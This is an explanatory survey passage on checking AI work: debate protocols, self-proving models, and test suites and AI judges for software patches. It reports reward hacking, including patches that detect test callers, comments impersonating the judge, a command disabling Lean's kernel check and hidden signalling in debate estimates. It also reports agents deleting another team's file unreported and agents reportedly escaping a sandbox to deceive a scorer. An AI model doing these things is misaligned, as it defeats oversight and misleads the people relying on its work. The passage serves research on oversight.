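The judge also needs to read only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. Reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, is enough for every problem that efficient debates can solve.

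However, perfect play is a strong assumption. In the shortest debate about a graph, Alice claims that it has no colouring, and Bob then tries to produce one. If Bob has unlimited computing power, his failure proves that Alice is right, but a real language model may fail to find a colouring that exists. The supervisor then has unproven answers from two models instead of one.

In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a picture of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if that program could change its claim during the game.

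People are less predictable judges than classifiers. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and suggested majority votes, training, or limiting debates to questions that people judge well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people as judges. The participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific development, once before reading an exchange and once after. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

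Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. An exchange with a single adviser arguing for one side left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weighted votes by groups of judges did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is decent evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but individual judges were still poor, since guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

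Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest side needs only polynomial time and still wins against an opponent without that limit. Alice writes out every step of a computation, which may include many human judgements, and Bob names one step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

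The theorem assumes that a person could have checked the whole argument by reading it, and that both debating models can predict what people would say at each step. It also assumes the judge can question separate copies of the models, which can't coordinate their answers.

Since people disagree, a second version uses probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one as flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

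Small errors in such estimates can add up. The theorem therefore requires that if every human probability changes by at most some small amount, the final probability changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the printed protocol takes 192 × 150² × log 100 samples, or about 20 million, to settle one dispute. No school or company could run it as printed, though the constants are surely loose and a Lean version of the proof uses different ones.

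A more basic objection is that Alice has to write out the entire argument, which may be impossible when the claim is that no colouring exists. The earlier recursive debates avoided this problem by expanding only the disputed part of the argument, but they have their own weakness.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that the product of two secret 300-digit primes is itself prime. A fast test tells Bob that this is false. Alice divides the possible divisors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but finding it amounts to factoring the number, so Bob will probably challenge a true claim and lose the debate.

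This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which came up in experiments with human debaters before anyone had a theory of it. It contradicts the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Alice can easily produce the argument and Bob can't find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task from finding the false claim to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error.

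In the example, Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. If Alice can't find the divisor either, Alice will usually pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that range into ten again, the error at the next level is about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument that nobody can assess.

The theorem needs two conditions for an honest Alice to win. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim it raises, and the argument must be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for a fairly small number ρ. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, for example, the claim that most studies favour it has ρ = 4. The protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice,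 but the extra computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims per step. One factor in it is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Many correct arguments are unstable, and the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones, and that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. This is reasonable for medical evidence, but the limitation is serious for a proof by cases, where a single wrong case invalidates the conclusion and ρ equals the number of cases. If each case splits into further cases, the numbers of cases multiply, and the protocol loses its advantage over reading the whole argument. It therefore doesn't offer a way to confirm with little work that a graph has no colouring.

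The first version of the theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities, was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Doing without the second prover

Chen and colleagues object more generally that debate needs two equally able models, incentives that really make them oppose each other, and at least one model that tells the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the result of a computation is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small share ε of the human answers change. The checker can then spot-check the answers. In one version it needs to check only on the order of 1/ε answers, which is on the order of a hundred when ε is 1%.

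Some robustness is still necessary. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with a black box. The colouring with one clash shows why. If the result depends on 2,198 separate human answers all being right, and no formula connects them, a checker with no opponent to guide it must ask for nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, which seems feasible for many practical tasks.

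Even a debate with the correct verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that Alice can convey information the judge never asked for by slightly shifting the probabilities it reports in doubly-efficient debate. With the constants above and K = 1, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600 in each estimate. Each round conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This resembles the message hidden in the choice among proper colourings. Holland and colleagues propose looking for a persistent bias across many rounds, which reduces Alice's freedom to do this but doesn't remove it.

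### Experiments with AI critics

These theorems don't show whether real models will play well, so researchers have tested simpler debates on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of that model criticise the answer, and a weaker model judge it. They compared this with letting the solver argue for its answer unopposed. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of these pairings. The critic made no difference in the other two.

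Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added no measurable benefit. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that debate needs a fairly capable judge. Elasky and colleagues emphasise such a threshold in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

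Debate matters more as a training method, because training can teach a model to exploit its judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training, but did not improve after a single adviser was trained to persuade the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

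With a critic that trained alongside it, the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a supervisor without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited criticisms to 150 words. They think this kind of exploitation will probably occur by default. In an experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment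 by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge. So far, debate training has made judges harder to fool but has not made them sound.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Checking can be sound if the model learns to convince a fixed program instead of a person or another model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train *Self-Proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it in an exchange with a checker. Their experiment used greatest common divisors, for which the two multipliers from the first section can serve as a proof.

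By design, the checker must be sound against any model and on any input, apart from a small chance of error, while the model only has to succeed on most inputs. Like RLVR, the method only works on tasks for which somebody can write a checker.

Other researchers train the checker as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned checkers for tasks where nobody can write one by hand. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model against a weaker checker also made its solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

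## Software patches: when tests and judges stand in for a proof

Colouring checkers, proof assistants and interactive protocols all start from an exact statement of what counts as correct, but most software requests don't include one. A user describes a fault in a few sentences, and a programmer or a language model responds with a *patch*, a change to the program's code. A supervisor usually decides whether to accept the patch by running a *test suite*, a list of inputs with the outputs they should produce.

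Suppose a school's timetabling software has six slots and a function that returns how far apart two exams are. It subtracts the first slot number from the second, and a user complains that for slots 5 and 2 it returns −3 instead of 3. The test suite has three cases: slots 2 and 5 should give 3, slots 5 and 2 should give 3, and slots 4 and 4 should give 0. A model submits this patch:

```
def gap(a, b):
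    return (b - a) % 6
```

In Python, `% 6` gives the remainder after division by 6, which turns −3 into 3, so all three tests pass. But for slots 6 and 5 the function now returns 5, when the correct answer is 1. It is wrong for 12 of the 36 possible pairs, hardly better than the original, which was wrong for 15.

With only 36 pairs, the school could test them all, and the suite would then be as good as the loop over a graph's m edges, which are the only places a colouring can go wrong. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and any test suite covers a tiny share of them. A patch is right only if no input produces a wrong output, and like "no colouring exists", this is a claim that something does not exist.

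Tests are therefore spot checks, but weaker than those in the previous section, where the prover had to commit itself before the supervisor chose where to look. Testing three pairs of slots drawn at random after the model had submitted its patch would expose the mistake 70% of the time. A fixed suite tests the same cases every time, so a model that can read it, or make many attempts against it, can write a patch that works only on those cases.

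Lean could prove that a function returns the right distance for all inputs, but somebody would first have to write down what "right" means, which is easy for this function and very hard for a web browser.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch?

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each comes with tests and a *reference patch*, the fix that the project adopted. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan gave the model the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the reference patch, then ran the passing patches alongside the reference patch on further inputs chosen by another model.

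On 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%, at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. The first version of the paper, in June, gave 28.6% because it mistakenly included three tasks on which every passing patch was the correct fix, in most cases line for line.

Some of the other patches were blatant. One checked whether particular test functions were calling it and behaved differently if so, and another worked only for the file names in the tests.

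The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average, or 32.0% when it could not see any of the reference patch. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. A bug report may leave some cases open, and a patch that differs from the reference in those cases may be fine. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. The sample is small and comes from only two projects.

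Wrong patches pass tests less often when nobody has asked the model to cheat. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the data used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% differed from the reference on a case in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged most of the differences harmless, such as a change in formatting, but judged 6.9% of all the patches wrong. One of the wrong patches checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded.

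Other estimates are much higher. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 19.78% of the leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches as wrong, but cites a tool, TestJack, that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts.

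These two estimates come from different models and attempts, and Rajan's is a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and three AI verdicts went against it. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of almost fifty. Unlike correct colouring checkers, which always agree about a colouring, two careful people can disagree about whether a patch is wrong, and much of the gap probably comes from how strictly each method defines a wrong patch.

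Tests of scientific results held up better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had up to an hour per task to fool the graders of 61 scientific computing tasks and failed every time. Rajan then tried the simpler method of spoiling correct results, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders tested this way accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the required locations were not numbers.

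### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether training on a test suite that accepts wrong programs harms a model. It used the natural gaps in a real test suite and followed a plan registered before the results were known. Two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters were trained using 250 short Python problems. One copy earned its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a newer set of about 105 per problem. The training was otherwise identical and lasted 400 steps for each copy. The experiment was run five times with different random seeds.

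On problems outside the training set, the copy with the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The registered plan had set the largest acceptable loss at 1.5 points, so the loss from using the leaky tests was well within that limit.

Training had certainly rewarded wrong answers. Before training, a quick check of the untrained model's programs had flagged 77 of the problems as leaky. On those, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of defects in the stricter tests, such as inputs the problem did not allow, or because they ran out of time.

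There was no damage, probably because the model never learned to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they earn the same reward, so training favours neither. Two other small models gave similar results.

This null result is useful, but training improved the models by only about two points in total, and the data don't quite rule out a loss of 0.75 points, about a third of that gain. The gaps also differed from the planted ones that made Egashira and colleagues' models collapse. Their models could earn the reward on every problem with one word, whereas each gap in these tests belongs to a single problem and has to be found separately. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to find such gaps, but Claude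 Sonnet 5.5 found them on more than half of Rajan's tasks when asked.

### How often agents cheat

Several companies now sell models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the average rate for each of 20 models over 25 scenarios.

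Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

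OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order among the best models means little, but margins of that size could not explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

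A low rate in these scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

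Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A supervisor who rejects a bad patch should therefore also hide it from the other agents. Colourings don't need this precaution, because a copied clash fails the same check.

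### Tasks that need a judge

No test can tell whether two polite emails both give a landlord the right message, so developers often use another language model as the judge for such tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for agents that run errands on a simulated phone, such as arranging meetings, ordering taxis and updating contacts. People labelled 450 runs as successes or failures, and the paper compared two kinds of checker with those labels.

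| Checker | Agreement with people | Share of accepted runs that were successes | Share of successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Program with an AI judge for free text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

The first row implies that about 31% of the runs succeeded and that the judge accepted roughly a third of the failures. In the notation of Rad and colleagues, the judge's J is about 0.5, which would be enough for training if its mistakes were random. But they may not be random, because an agent in training can look for whatever makes the judge accept a patch.

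The better checker leaves much less to the judge. For every errand, people wrote down in advance the actions that change something, such as sending a message or deleting an appointment. A program confirms that the agent took these actions, in the right order and at the right time where that matters. It also checks that fixed details, such as the recipient, match exactly. The AI judge assesses only free text, such as the wording of the message, and the checker includes safeguards against manipulation there too. Froger and colleagues list "judge-hacking" among the problems they found. The model in the previous section that wrote comments impersonating its judge is an example.

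This fix works for benchmarks and training, where someone can prepare the list of actions. A person who gives an agent a new task has no such list, and writing one could take longer than doing the task.

AI judges can also be wrong about questions a program could settle. Rajan asked a model to write extra tests that would catch the wrong patches, and an AI judge to decide whether each test would. Of the tests that ran properly, 61.9% rejected the reference patch, so they would have blocked the correct fix. Running the code could settle 61 of the judge's favourable verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In the version without a preliminary check against the reference, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

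Rajan concludes that patches should be judged by execution wherever possible, and Stechly and colleagues drew the same advice from GPT-4's colourings. But not every case can be settled that way. In Rajan's audit of the training data, AI reviewers judged whether patches that differed from the reference were actually wrong, and two of them agreed on 79% of the cases.

### Right answers and wrong conduct

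Better tests and judges would still miss harmful actions if they checked only the result. The agent that deleted another team's file did free up the space, so a check on the amount of free space would have passed it.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the attackers were trying to find the benchmark's answers. A stolen answer can be correct, so checking it would not detect the theft.

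Catching such behaviour requires examining the whole run. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag any that broke the rules or exceeded the permitted scope. The institute refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. It still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

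Monitoring has the same weakness as testing. The claim that an agent did nothing wrong covers every action it took, and any list of forbidden actions will be incomplete. The Gaia2 checker comes close to checking all of an agent's conduct, since it examines every action that changes something on the phone. But it doesn't penalise reading, so an agent that opened all of the user's private messages to find one address would still pass.

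A supervisor can avoid part of the problem by restricting what the solver can do. A program that colours graphs needs no internet connection and no access to its checker. Rajan describes an attack in which the submission contained a custom Lean command that switched off the kernel's check, so the grader accepted a proof that the kernel had never verified. The checker from the mathematics section was sound, but the solver could reach it. Agents that have to send emails and change files need wide access, so a supervisor can't restrict them as much.

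### When checking takes most of the time

A supervisor can ignore the time it takes to check a colouring, but often not the time it takes to review software. Suppose an engineer spends three hours writing a patch and another hour reviewing it. If a model writes the patch in a minute, she can finish nearly four times as many patches. Even if the model wrote it instantly, she could finish only four times as many, because each patch would still take an hour to review. To finish more, she would have to review faster or less carefully.

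This also undermines the simple method that worked for GPT-4, collecting 15 answers and using the checker to pick a correct one. If each patch takes an hour to review, it could take 15 hours to find a correct one that someone could have written by hand in three.

Automatic tests save much of this work, but people have to maintain the tests. The developers of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired version, it still found them for 23.

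Models can do some of the maintenance. Rajan's pipeline found 324 wrong patches in one set of training data, and for 290 of them it produced a new test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. The main checks on SWE-bench Verified cost only about $14 in model use. But each new test closes a gap that somebody has already found, and doesn't show how many are left.

### Is checking easier than producing?

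The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that checking work is not generally easier than doing it, although much of the hope for supervising AI rests on the idea that it is. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program will ever stop.

Similarly, the generators that planted a hidden colouring could quickly produce 3-colourable graphs, although deciding whether a given graph is 3-colourable is NP-complete.

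Neither example contradicts the definition of NP, which concerns answers that come with a certificate. Wentworth compares producing one freely chosen example with judging any example that someone else might choose. A supervisor who faces an untrusted solver has to do the second, and the solver may pick exactly the examples that she can't judge.

The usual reply is that she doesn't have to judge them. If she asks for a program that stops and can't follow the one she receives, she can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. If she asks for a 3-colourable graph, she can reject any that comes without a colouring. The generator already has the colouring and can attach it with no extra work.

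This reply is convincing when the supervisor knows she can't verify something, but weaker when the work looks fine and isn't. Someone who wants to hide a flaw in a program needs only one place to put it, so a reviewer has to examine the whole program. Defenders of the reply argue that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so a second model could search for flaws, as in debate. But confirming and fixing each reported flaw doesn't prove that none remain. We know of few flaws that nobody could confirm, but this is little reassurance because we would not usually notice them.

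So the reply works only if the supervisor requires positive evidence that the work is right, instead of accepting any work she finds no fault with. Her checker is then sound but incomplete, in the terms of the first section, which means it also rejects some good work. Many websites make this choice when they forbid visitors to post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages. Harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML, so these sites allow only a few simple formatting options.

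A supervisor who wants programs that always stop could accept only those in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. All of these programs stop, but the rule provably excludes some useful programs that also always stop. One is an interpreter that can run any program the rule accepts. She would have to refuse the interpreter or verify it some other way.

Strict tests already reject some correct software patches. In an audit cited by Rajan, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the tasks with faulty tests alone make up about 16% of it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove some of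 their stronger tests because, on 53 of the 500 tasks, they required some particular behaviour of the reference patch that a valid alternative might not share.

Test suites written by language models often accept wrong patches or reject right ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this with 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Rajan reports that only 9.21% of the model-written suites accepted the right patches and rejected the wrong ones. However, the benchmark counts a patch as right if it passes the official tests, so it penalises a new suite for catching an error those tests missed.

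How readily a supervisor should refuse unconfirmed work depends on how much damage a mistake does. Suppose that 80 of 100 patches are right and the supervisor can confirm 50 of those. If a right patch is worth 1 and a wrong one does damage c, accepting everything is worth 80 − 20c and accepting only the confirmed patches is worth 50, so refusing the rest is better when c is greater than 1.5. For a patch to a hospital's drug pumps, c might be in the thousands, which easily justifies refusing 30 good patches. For a draft of a school newsletter, c may be close to zero, and accepting only confirmed work would lose more than a third of the useful work to avoid mistakes that hardly matter.

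The amount of valuable work lost by rejecting what a supervisor can't confirm can also change as solvers adapt. A model rewarded only for work its supervisor can confirm has an incentive to write simpler programs and attach better evidence, much as the model penalised for answering in English learned to answer in Chinese. But some valuable work may have no simple version, and a supervisor who rejects it will not find out what she has missed.
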